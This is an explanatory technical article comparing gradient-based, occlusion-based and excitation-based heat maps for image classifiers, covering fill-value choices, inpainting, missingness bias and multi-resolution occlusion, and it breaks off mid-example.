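# Occlusion and excitation heat maps for neural networks, and how they differ from gradient heat maps

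## What a heat map shows and how gradients produce one

An attribution method takes a trained neural network, one input and one of the network's possible answers, and produces a heat map, or attribution map. The map is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region contributed to that answer. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat", from a fixed list. If the classifier works roughly as intended, a map for "gazelle" is bright on the gazelle. People use these maps to find faults in networks and to check single decisions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

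Gradient heat maps take the least computation. They are made from the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the input pixels. Occlusion maps come from a cruder method, which hides part of the picture and records how far the output falls. Excitation maps come from a signal that runs backwards through the network from the output to the pixels, as a gradient does, but follows a different rule. Occlusion and excitation maps are easiest to understand by comparison with the gradient, and understanding the gradient takes a little knowledge of how a classifier computes its answer.

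### From pixels to a class score

A computer usually stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour picture as three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A classifier turns these numbers into an answer through a series of layers, each of which performs a simple calculation on the output of the layer before. The calculations contain numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network labels a large set of example pictures well.

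Most of the layers that matter here are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives the formula

$$Z(u,v) = b + \sum_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} K(k,i,j)\,X(k,u+i,v+j),$$

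where $X$ is the input, $k$ runs over its channels (three for a colour picture), $K$ is a filter $r$ numbers wide and $b$ is a constant learned in training. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere. Shift the picture and the output shifts with it, a property that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls equivariance to translation.

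Next, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one linear formula. The resulting grid is a feature map, the activations that one channel of a convolutional layer produces for an image. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. Many networks then shrink the maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block. The small classifier in the CIFAR-10 paper pools three times, so if the convolutions preserve size, a 32-by-32-pixel image becomes a 4-by-4 grid in each channel.

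The receptive field of a unit (one position in one feature map) is the region of the picture that affects its activation. It grows from stage to stage because the filtering and shrinking repeat, as *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) explains. One 3-by-3 filter covers a patch 3 pixels wide, a second on top of it covers 5, and pooling in between speeds the growth. An early unit can therefore respond to an edge and a late one to something the size of a face, but the late unit is on a much coarser grid.

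The final layers combine all this into one number per class, the class score $S_c$, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

To visualise a single class, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the class score rather than the probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of other classes. If there are only two classes, and "dog" scores 5 and "cat" scores 3, the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If the score for "cat" drops to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a dog has not changed.

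Training also requires calculating how the output would respond to a change in each weight, which is done by backpropagation. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying the derivatives of successive steps together by the chain rule. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero if it was negative. Continuing back to the picture gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel.

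### The gradient map and three repairs

Simonyan and colleagues motivated their map with a linear model. If the score were just $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the pixels, then the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like linear, but close to any particular picture $x$ a linear formula approximates it, and the weights of that formula are the derivatives. The gradient map is their size:

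$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

For a colour picture they took the largest of the three values at each pixel. The whole map costs one backward pass.

A gradient heat map carries information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used the brightest pixels to start a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4 per cent with five guesses per picture. The winner's was 29.9 per cent, but that system was trained with full supervision, while theirs learned from class labels alone.

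Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input accounts for how much of a feature is present, which the gradient alone leaves out. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that this product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to show that the derivative is the right guide to what to change and the product to what contributed. Let future capital be $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, even though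 the first supplies \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000. However, the product is zero wherever the input is zero, so if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background always scores zero.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the picture with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

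SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, because the gradient can change sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a very slightly noisy copy. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel varied widely. The researchers settled on noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little gain beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with about 50 samples and noise of 5 to 20 per cent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Taking absolute values before averaging, as many people do, gives a result that is not the gradient of any smoothed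 network.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline picture $x'$, often plain black, to the real one:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients addresses saturation, in which a feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative of zero because the score has already levelled off. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The resulting scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

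### Tiny changes and large ones

The smallest example of saturation has one input. Let $f(x) = \min(1, x)$, which rises in step with $x$ up to 1 and is flat from there on, and let $x = 3$. The derivative at 3 is 0, so the gradient map gives $x$ no credit, and neither does gradient times input. SmoothGrad with modest noise gives practically 0 as well, since almost every noisy copy still lies on the flat part. Now hide the input by replacing 3 with 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, a drop of 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives

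$$(3-0)\int_0^1 f'(3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1,$$

because the derivative is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards.

So a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and occlusion measures the effect of a large one. The agreement between occlusion and integrated gradients in the example is no accident. Take a picture $x$ and let $x^{\circ}$ be the same picture with a patch $p$ hidden under some fill value, such as grey or black. Fade the patch back in by letting $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 in $x^{\circ} + \alpha(x - x^{\circ})$. The chain rule gives the rate at which the score changes along the way, and integrating that rate gives the total change:

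$$S_c(x) - S_c(x^{\circ}) = \sum_{i \in p} (x_i - x^{\circ}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x^{\circ} + \alpha(x-x^{\circ})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The left side of the equation is the drop in the score under occlusion, and the right side is the gradient integrated along the path from the occluded picture to the original. Only pixels in the patch appear in the sum, because the others don't change along the path. Ancona and colleagues give the version for one pixel and a fill value of zero. The equation holds even though ReLUs put kinks in the score, because the kinks don't affect the integral.

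This identity shows that occlusion uses the average derivative over the whole path, while a plain gradient map uses only the derivative at one end, where $\alpha = 1$. If the score were a linear function of the patch, the two would hold the same information, and the drop for a zero fill would equal gradient times input summed over the patch. The more the score departs from linear along the path, the more the two differ. Occlusion also differs from integrated gradients because it changes only one patch at a time and has a new starting point for each patch, whereas integrated gradients in its usual form fades in the entire picture at once from a single baseline.

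Even a large change to one input can leave the output unchanged if another input makes up for it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with two inputs that amounts to $\min(1, a+b)$, with $a = b = 1$. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so occluding one input at a time gives both a score of zero, as the gradient does. Yet removing both takes the output down to 0. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, gives each input half the credit. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy (if either ear is enough to identify a dog, hiding one ear has no effect), so the results of any occlusion method depend heavily on the size of the hidden region and on which regions are hidden together.

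### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

A raw gradient map of a photograph tends to show scattered speckles, only roughly concentrated around the object. Smilkov and colleagues raised the possibility that the speckle is accurate, and that pixels scattered across the picture are central to the network's decision.

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They replaced the upper left corner of every training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a network on these pictures. The patch carried no information about the class, and the network's accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps still highlighted the patch. Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful, which is a little strong, because a non-zero derivative means that the score does respond to the patch, if only slightly. The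 experiment does show that a pixel can be bright without being useful for classification. Their explanation is that the network never filters out irrelevant features. Those features pass through the ReLUs as long as they are positive, and the repeated multiplication in the backward pass then amplifies them.

The network's architecture also contributes to the speckle. Max-pooling sends the whole derivative to the largest number in each block and nothing to the others, which leaves a checkerboard. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine-grained noise to this step and to striding, where a filter skips positions as it slides. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, so learning is not the cause, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. They also found that the gradient predicted the effect of small changes almost as well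 after they filtered out its fine detail. This is fairly good evidence that much of the speckle is unnecessary even for predicting those effects, which is what a gradient is for.

Gradients also get noisier as networks get deeper. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), the gradients of a plain 50-layer network are indistinguishable from white noise, while skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve some structure. These explanations are compatible, and it isn't clear how much of the noise each accounts for. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still finds noisy, diffuse maps in ordinarily trained networks. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, produces sharper but sometimes brittle maps. Some of the noise therefore comes from the network itself, and changing the attribution method won't remove it.

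### Three ways beyond the gradient

One way to make a heat map is to change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. In the simplest version, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a grey patch slides across the image. Later versions vary the patch size, average over random masks or search for the best mask. The basic experiment needs no gradient, so it works on a network whose internals are hidden, but it can take hundreds or thousands of runs, while a gradient map takes one backward pass. Muzellec and colleagues found that the extra computation produced more faithful maps. Another drawback, which Sarpong and Commey note, is that an image with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

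Another approach keeps the backward pass but changes its rule. Guided backpropagation, an early example, discards negative signals at each ReLU as well as those the ordinary rule blocks. Excitation backpropagation changes the rule more, passing probabilities down through positive weights only.

The remaining method stops the backward pass at a late layer and uses that layer's feature maps. Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++ weight each feature map using gradients of the class score, add up the weighted maps and enlarge the sum to the size of the image.

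### Resolution, localisation and faithfulness

A heat map can be good in one respect and poor in another, and much of the disagreement about these methods comes from confusing the two.

Resolution is the size of the smallest image region that a method can score separately. A gradient map has the finest possible resolution, with one score per pixel. A map from the 4-by-4 grid in the CIFAR-10 example has one score per block of 8 by 8 pixels, even if stretching makes it look smooth.

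Localisation is how well a heat map falls on the object that people have marked. It is easy to measure on pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. Faithfulness is how well a heat map reflects what the network used, whether or not a person would have used it. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map is bright on the water and scores badly on localisation. Sundararajan and colleagues reported a mild case in which integrated gradients highlighted both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf under it. With a box drawn around the butterfly, highlighting the leaf counts as a localisation error, though the leaf may well have helped the classification.

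Looking at the map does not settle such cases, because viewers prefer maps that match their expectations. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that a plausible heat map is not enough evidence, and that a test of faithfulness has to alter the picture and measure the response. Ancona and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which looks sensible because the hole is what makes it a zero. Occlusion of single pixels produced a more scattered map without that feature. They then blanked out pixels in the order each map ranked them. The output changed faster with the occlusion ranking at first, but faster with the integrated gradients ranking after about 20 pixels. They interpret this to mean that occlusion had ranked the pixels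 well individually, while integrated gradients had ranked them well as a group.

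## Sliding a grey square over the image

A classifier can label a photograph of a dog correctly because of the dog, or because of the lawn the dog is lying on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over images to test whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. The experiment fills one short section of a paper mainly about another way of visualising networks, but many later methods that alter the input build on it.

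### Three photographs

The network had eight layers, and Zeiler and Fergus had trained it on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They moved the square across three test photographs and drew two maps of the output for each. One map showed the probability of the correct class at each position of the square, and the other showed the most probable class.

The first photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable class was still "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was in view. Unlike the probability map, the second map therefore shows which class becomes most probable when the evidence for the original one is covered.

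Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of whichever feature map in the last convolutional layer responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. In a picture of a car, this feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the feature map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on a dog. A feature can therefore be very active but have little to do with the network's answer.

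"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" concludes from three photographs that the network was locating the objects. The evidence is good for those photographs, because covering parts of them changed the network's answer. Three photographs can't establish what the network does in general, though. A small square is also better at detecting reliance on an object than reliance on context. If a lawn fills half the picture, the square leaves most of it visible, so the probability may hardly change even if the network depends on grass.

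### From a moving square to a heat map

To make a heat map this way, first run the network on the unaltered picture $x$ and note the class score $S_c(x)$. Put the square in the top left corner, run the network again and subtract the new score from the old one. Then move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole picture row by row. Let $m_p$ be a mask that is 0 inside the square at position $p$ and 1 everywhere else, and let $u$ be a picture made of the fill value, such as plain grey. The occluded picture and the score drop are

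$$x^{(p)} = m_p \odot x + (1-m_p)\odot u, \qquad D_p = S_c(x) - S_c\big(x^{(p)}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. (Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability instead of the drop, so important regions have low values on their maps.)

If the stride is smaller than the square, neighbouring positions overlap and most pixels lie under several squares. The usual rule, which the software library Captum follows, is to average the drops:

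$$M_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{p\,\ni\, i} D_p.$$

The sum is over the $n_i$ squares that cover pixel $i$. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) instead assigns each drop to the pixel at the centre of the square and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture. Either way the map is blurry, because a pixel also gets credit for the other pixels under the same square.

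For a picture 224 pixels wide, a 35-pixel square moved with a stride of 9 has $(224-35)/9+1=22$ positions along each side. The map therefore takes $22\times 22=484$ forward passes, plus one for the unaltered picture, whereas a gradient map takes a single backward pass. Agarwal and Nguyen used a 29-pixel square with a stride of 3, which gives 66 positions along each side and 4,356 runs. However, every forward pass produces scores for all the classes, so the same 484 runs yield a map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the gradient method needs a new backward pass for each.

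### Negative values

A negative $D_p$ means that the class score rose when the square covered the region, so the region counted against the class. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, describe a photograph that a network classified as "cockatoo". The bird's face supported that class, but parts of its body counted against it. They suggest that the network took those parts as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf".

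The sign of a gradient shows whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the score, not whether the pixel's current content supports the class. The standard gradient map discards this sign by taking absolute values.

The meaning of a negative value also depends on which output is measured, because a class's probability can change when a rival class's score changes. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' examples, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three class scores looked much alike, but the maps for the three probabilities differed, and the ears distinguished one kind of elephant from another.

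When they worked with probabilities, Zintgraf and colleagues measured the change in log odds:

$$\log_2\frac{P_c(x)}{1-P_c(x)} - \log_2\frac{P_c(x^{(p)})}{1-P_c(x^{(p)})}.$$

A fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.50 takes the odds from 4:1 to 1:1, a loss of 2 bits. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96 takes them from 99:1 to 24:1, which is also a loss of about 2 bits, but it would barely show on a map of plain probabilities. Such a map can therefore make a region look unimportant just because the network was very confident to begin with.

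### A method that needs only the outputs

Occlusion requires no access to weights, layers or derivatives, so it works on a commercial service that returns only scores, and on systems with no useful derivative. If a service returns only its top answer, one can still draw the second of Zeiler and Fergus's maps.

The same property lets people apply occlusion to systems other than classifiers. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) hide the region that contains a named concept and compare the outputs before and after. They found that several state-of-the-art programs for captioning photographs tended to write about men when the picture contained a tie and about women when it contained a cake.

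Someone with access to the network's internals can also measure how the square affects any layer. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and checked whether the features in a given layer changed in the same direction each time. In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than covering a random part of the dog, with disagreement scores of 0.07 to 0.08 against 0.11. By layer 7, most of the difference was gone. They took the layer 5 result as a sign that the network matches corresponding parts of different dogs to some degree.

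### When two regions carry the same evidence

The function $\min(1, a+b)$ from Shrikumar and colleagues, in which either input can make up for the loss of the other, becomes more troubling for occlusion with an irrelevant input added. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2), \qquad x_1=x_2=x_3=1,$$

and hide an input by setting it to 0.

| Hidden inputs | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | – |
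| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 0 |

The output falls only when both relevant inputs are hidden. Hiding one input at a time therefore gives all three a score of zero, so the resulting map can't distinguish the two that determine the output from the one that has no effect.

Sarpong and Commey describe the problem using the Shapley value, a game-theory measure that averages an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. Adding $x_1$ contributes 0 if $x_2$ is present and 1 if it is absent, which averages to one half. The irrelevant $x_3$ gets 0. Occlusion measures an input's contribution only when all the others are present, and in that case $x_1$ contributes 0.

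A wider patch helps if the duplicates are neighbours. Suppose the three inputs are pixels in a row and the patch covers two at a time. The drop is 1 when the patch covers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0 when it covers $x_2$ and $x_3$. Averaging the drops for each pixel over the patches that cover it gives scores of 1, one half and 0. The irrelevant pixel now scores lowest, but $x_2$ scores half as much as $x_1$ even though they are duplicates. If $x_3$ sits between the other two, no position of the patch covers both relevant pixels and the map is zero again. No patch size solves this, because a single square can't cover the evidence at opposite ends of a picture without covering everything in between.

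### What to put inside the square

An ordinary convolutional network cannot represent part of an image as missing, so it processes the grey square as part of the scene. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) point out in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* that the score may therefore drop because the covered region is important, or only because the network was not trained on images with such squares.

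A square filled with zeros can be grey or black, depending on when it is added. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training pictures (the dataset mean) before passing an image to the network. Zero means black before that step and the average colour after it, which for ImageNet is a brownish grey. Tokas and colleagues note that a constant colour removes all the texture and shading but leaves a flat patch that can itself trigger a response. The effect on the pixel values also depends on the object's colour. A black square over black hair changes them very little, while a white square changes them a lot.

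A network can respond strongly to the patch itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out many 16-by-16 patches in a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. Depending on which patches they removed, the network answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". Across thousands of pictures with half the area blacked out, the answers were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". Filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour or random pixels gave much the same result.

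Jain and colleagues also tested how fill colour affects heat maps made with LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores. They made LIME maps of the same pictures with eight fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions matched from one colour to another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

These experiments disrupt the image more than a single sliding square does, since a 35-pixel square covers only 2.4 per cent of it and doesn't produce a crossword pattern. But a single square also has some effect of this kind. With a 53-pixel grey square, Agarwal and Nguyen found that the probability of the correct class changed by 0.09 on average even when the square lay outside the box around the object. Some of that change may reflect real reliance on the background, but the average was only 0.04 when they filled the same squares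 with realistic content, so the grey probably caused much of the original change.

Random pixel values are one attempt at a neutral fill. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square may add features to the picture, and that random values make this less likely. However, random values have a harsh texture of their own. Blurring avoids both the hard edge and the texture but leaves part of the original evidence in place. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32.

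They compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds by cutting out the bird along its outline and filling the hole. A classifier that named 92.3 per cent of the untouched birds correctly still got 26.4 per cent right after blurring, 13.3 per cent with grey, 8.9 per cent with generated background and 4.4 per cent with noise. Noise removed the most evidence, but it isn't necessarily the best fill, because the test doesn't measure how much misleading new evidence each fill adds.

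### Filling the hole with something plausible

In prediction difference analysis, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the fixed colour with sampled pixels. For each 10-by-10 patch, a simple statistical model uses the border of a surrounding 14-by-14 patch to generate ten versions of the hidden pixels that fit it. The network classifies all ten pictures, and the average probability serves as its output when the patch is unknown. The resulting maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with patches copied from the same place in other photographs. Each picture took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network, because the patch moves one pixel at a time and each position needs ten runs.

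With sampling, a patch gets a high value on the map only if it is both important for the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. If the middle of a saxophone is easy to guess from the metal around it, the samples restore it and the class score hardly drops.

Generative inpainting takes the same idea further. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) filled hidden regions with samples from a neural network that generates content to match the rest of the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen used such an inpainter in the sliding-patch method. The error in drawing a box around the object fell from 41.9 to 38.95 per cent, a modest gain, since using the whole picture as the box does about equally well.

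An inpainter may also restore what the square was supposed to hide. When the square covered part of a freight car, the inpainter completed the car. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a similar failure with rose hips, where the inpainter rebuilt the fruit from a thin rim left visible around the mask. Widening the mask by a few pixels hid the rim, and the classifier's confidence then dropped significantly. The reverse task, filling in the background around a visible object, is harder still. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter pasted feathers and beaks into the background around a bird.

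Inpainting makes most sense when someone wants to know how the network would respond if part of the image were different. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The drop in the score then measures how much less confident the network would be in the disease if the lesion were not there.

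### Leaving the region out altogether

With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, one can hide a region without choosing a fill value. The network cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can delete the region's tokens and leave the others with their original positions. This method is coarser because it removes whole patches. Jain and colleagues delete every token whose patch overlaps the region, so a 35-pixel square would remove an area at least 48 pixels wide.

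In their experiments the transformer mostly kept its original answer as tokens were deleted, or moved to a related class, while the ResNet-50 switched to unrelated ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of masked pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified and transformers got right. Part of the advantage comes from the type of network. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer instead of deleting tokens, it still did much better than the ResNet-50, though not as well as it did with tokens deleted.

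Painting over irrelevant pixels can make a vision transformer misclassify an image. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still in full view. An occlusion map of that scan could therefore give a high score to tissue that has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

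Their remedy corrects the outputs instead of changing the fill value. They collect the class scores $z$ for many pictures with parts blacked out, and fit a linear correction $Wz+b$ that moves them closer to the scores for the complete pictures. On several medical datasets this often reduced the bias more than retraining the network on masked pictures did, while filling with the mean colour worked inconsistently. The correction also improved the LIME maps on the brain scans. However, it may shrink some real drops along with the false ones, because it is fitted to recover the original scores even when the black patches covered something important.

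Tokas and colleagues choose the fill separately for each picture. They try up to seven fills, including black, white, blur and noise, and keep the one that best removes the concept, as measured by a separate network trained on pictures and text. The heat map then depends on both the classifier under study and how the second network represents the concept.

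## Occlusion at several patch sizes

Anyone making an occlusion map has to choose the size of the square before knowing how large the important parts of the picture are. A small square gives a detailed map, but it hides so little that the score may barely move, and it is more likely to leave duplicate evidence in view. A large square causes bigger drops in the score but blurs the map. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out in *Believe The HiPe* that finding a useful size can take many trials, which makes an already slow method slower.

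### Why no single size works

The Grad-CAM paper shows occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" made with squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide, and describes 35 pixels as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Zintgraf and colleagues, who filled the patch with sampled pixels, chose 10 pixels for much the same reason, although a 35-pixel square has about twelve times the area of a 10-pixel one. Both choices were based on how the maps looked, not on a test of faithfulness.

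Zintgraf and colleagues also tried removing one pixel at a time. They expected no effect, but the network's output changed measurably. However, they could make little sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the same trade-off for images of tissue, where large masks may remove several features together and small ones amplify noise. The trade-off also affects RISE, which averages over random masks. According to *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), its maps are coarse when the hidden regions are large and noisy when they are very small, unless it uses more than 10,000 masks.

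A linear model shows how much blur to expect. Suppose that hiding pixel $j$ always lowers the score by $v_j$, whatever else is hidden. The drop for a square is then the sum of the $v_j$ inside it. If a square $w$ pixels wide moves one pixel at a time, averaging the drops over all the squares that cover pixel $i$ gives

$$M_i = \sum_j v_j\left(1-\frac{|\Delta x|}{w}\right)\left(1-\frac{|\Delta y|}{w}\right),$$

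where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between $i$ and $j$, and the sum covers pixels less than $w$ away in both directions. A single important pixel therefore becomes a blot $2w-1$ pixels wide. That is 19 pixels for a 10-pixel square and 69 for a 35-pixel square, nearly a third of the width of a 224-pixel picture.

Zintgraf and colleagues found that their maps at different patch sizes were not simple averages of one another. If networks were linear, the large-square map would be a blurred copy of the single-pixel map, and there would be no need to compute it separately. In practice, hiding a large square can remove evidence that survives when any small part of the square is hidden alone, which is the main reason to combine several sizes.

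### Adding up maps of different sizes

The direct way to combine sizes is to run the whole procedure several times and average the results. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for networks that model judgements of image authenticity, with squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide centred on every pixel in turn:

$$M_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(D_i^{(3)} + D_i^{(17)} + D_i^{(65)}\right).$$

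This took around two hours per image across 60 variants of the networks. For a picture 224 pixels wide, three squares at every pixel would require 150,528 forward passes. The largest square size also dominates a plain average, because in the linear model a square 65 pixels wide over an evenly important region removes 469 times as much evidence as one 3 pixels wide.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Rostami (2021) introduced a much cheaper method in *Fast multi-resolution occlusion*, published in the journal Applied Intelligence. Fast Multi-resolution Occlusion, or FMO, hides regions at several resolutions. The two researchers describe how it combines the results in a follow-up paper, *Enhancing Performance of Occlusion-Based Explanation Methods by a Hierarchical Search Method* (2021). Each resolution $i$ has a grid $P_i$, and each cell of the grid holds the normalised change in the class probability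 when the corresponding region is hidden. FMO enlarges every grid to the size of the picture and takes a weighted sum:

$$M = \sum_i \gamma_i\,\mathrm{resize}(P_i).$$

Setting one weight $\gamma_i$ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the map for a single resolution.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Rostami timed FMO on ImageNet pictures with five networks: DenseNet121, InceptionV3, InceptionResNetV2, MobileNet and ResNet50. According to the follow-up paper, a map took between 0.59 seconds on MobileNet and 4.86 seconds on InceptionResNetV2. The original article compares FMO with five other methods, including meaningful perturbation and extremal perturbation, which use optimisation to find a mask.

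| Method | Average time as a multiple of FMO's |
|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | 24.84 |
| RISE | 11.87 |
| Extremal perturbation | 10.03 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 8.72 |
| LIME | 2.32 |

These ratios depend on the settings of the slower methods. If time is proportional to the number of passes, a method 24.84 times faster than sliding occlusion would use about 19 passes when the square stops at 484 positions, but about 175 when it stops at 4,356. The order of the methods can also change, since RISE is slower than extremal perturbation in the table but Cooper and colleagues found it about twice as fast. FMO is clearly much faster than sliding a square in small steps, but the exact factor won't carry over to other settings. *Fast multi-resolution occlusion* also reports better localisation than the competing methods on PASCAL VOC07 and COCO14, two collections of photographs with labelled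 objects.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Another way to save passes is to use large blocks to decide where to try small ones. As a generic illustration, not FMO's published algorithm, a program could divide a 224-pixel picture into 16 blocks, hide each in turn, and keep the four with the largest drops. It would then split each of those into quarters, test the quarters, keep the four with the largest drops, and split those too.

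| Step | Block width in pixels | Blocks tested | Share of the picture tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 56 | 16 | 100% |
| Inside the best four | 28 | 16 | 25% |
| Inside the best four of those | 14 | 16 | 6.25% |

The search takes 48 passes, while testing every 14-pixel block takes 256. Both need one more pass for the unaltered picture. Doubling the picture's width and height adds only one step of 16 passes to the search, for a total of 64, but raises the full grid to 1,024 passes. However, the search scores most of the picture only coarsely and never returns to a block it has discarded.

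Redundant evidence can make it discard the right block at the first step. Imagine a photograph with two identical clocks on opposite sides of a room, each inside its own 56-pixel block. Let the score for "wall clock" be

$$S = 6\max(a,b) + 0.5\,(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4),$$

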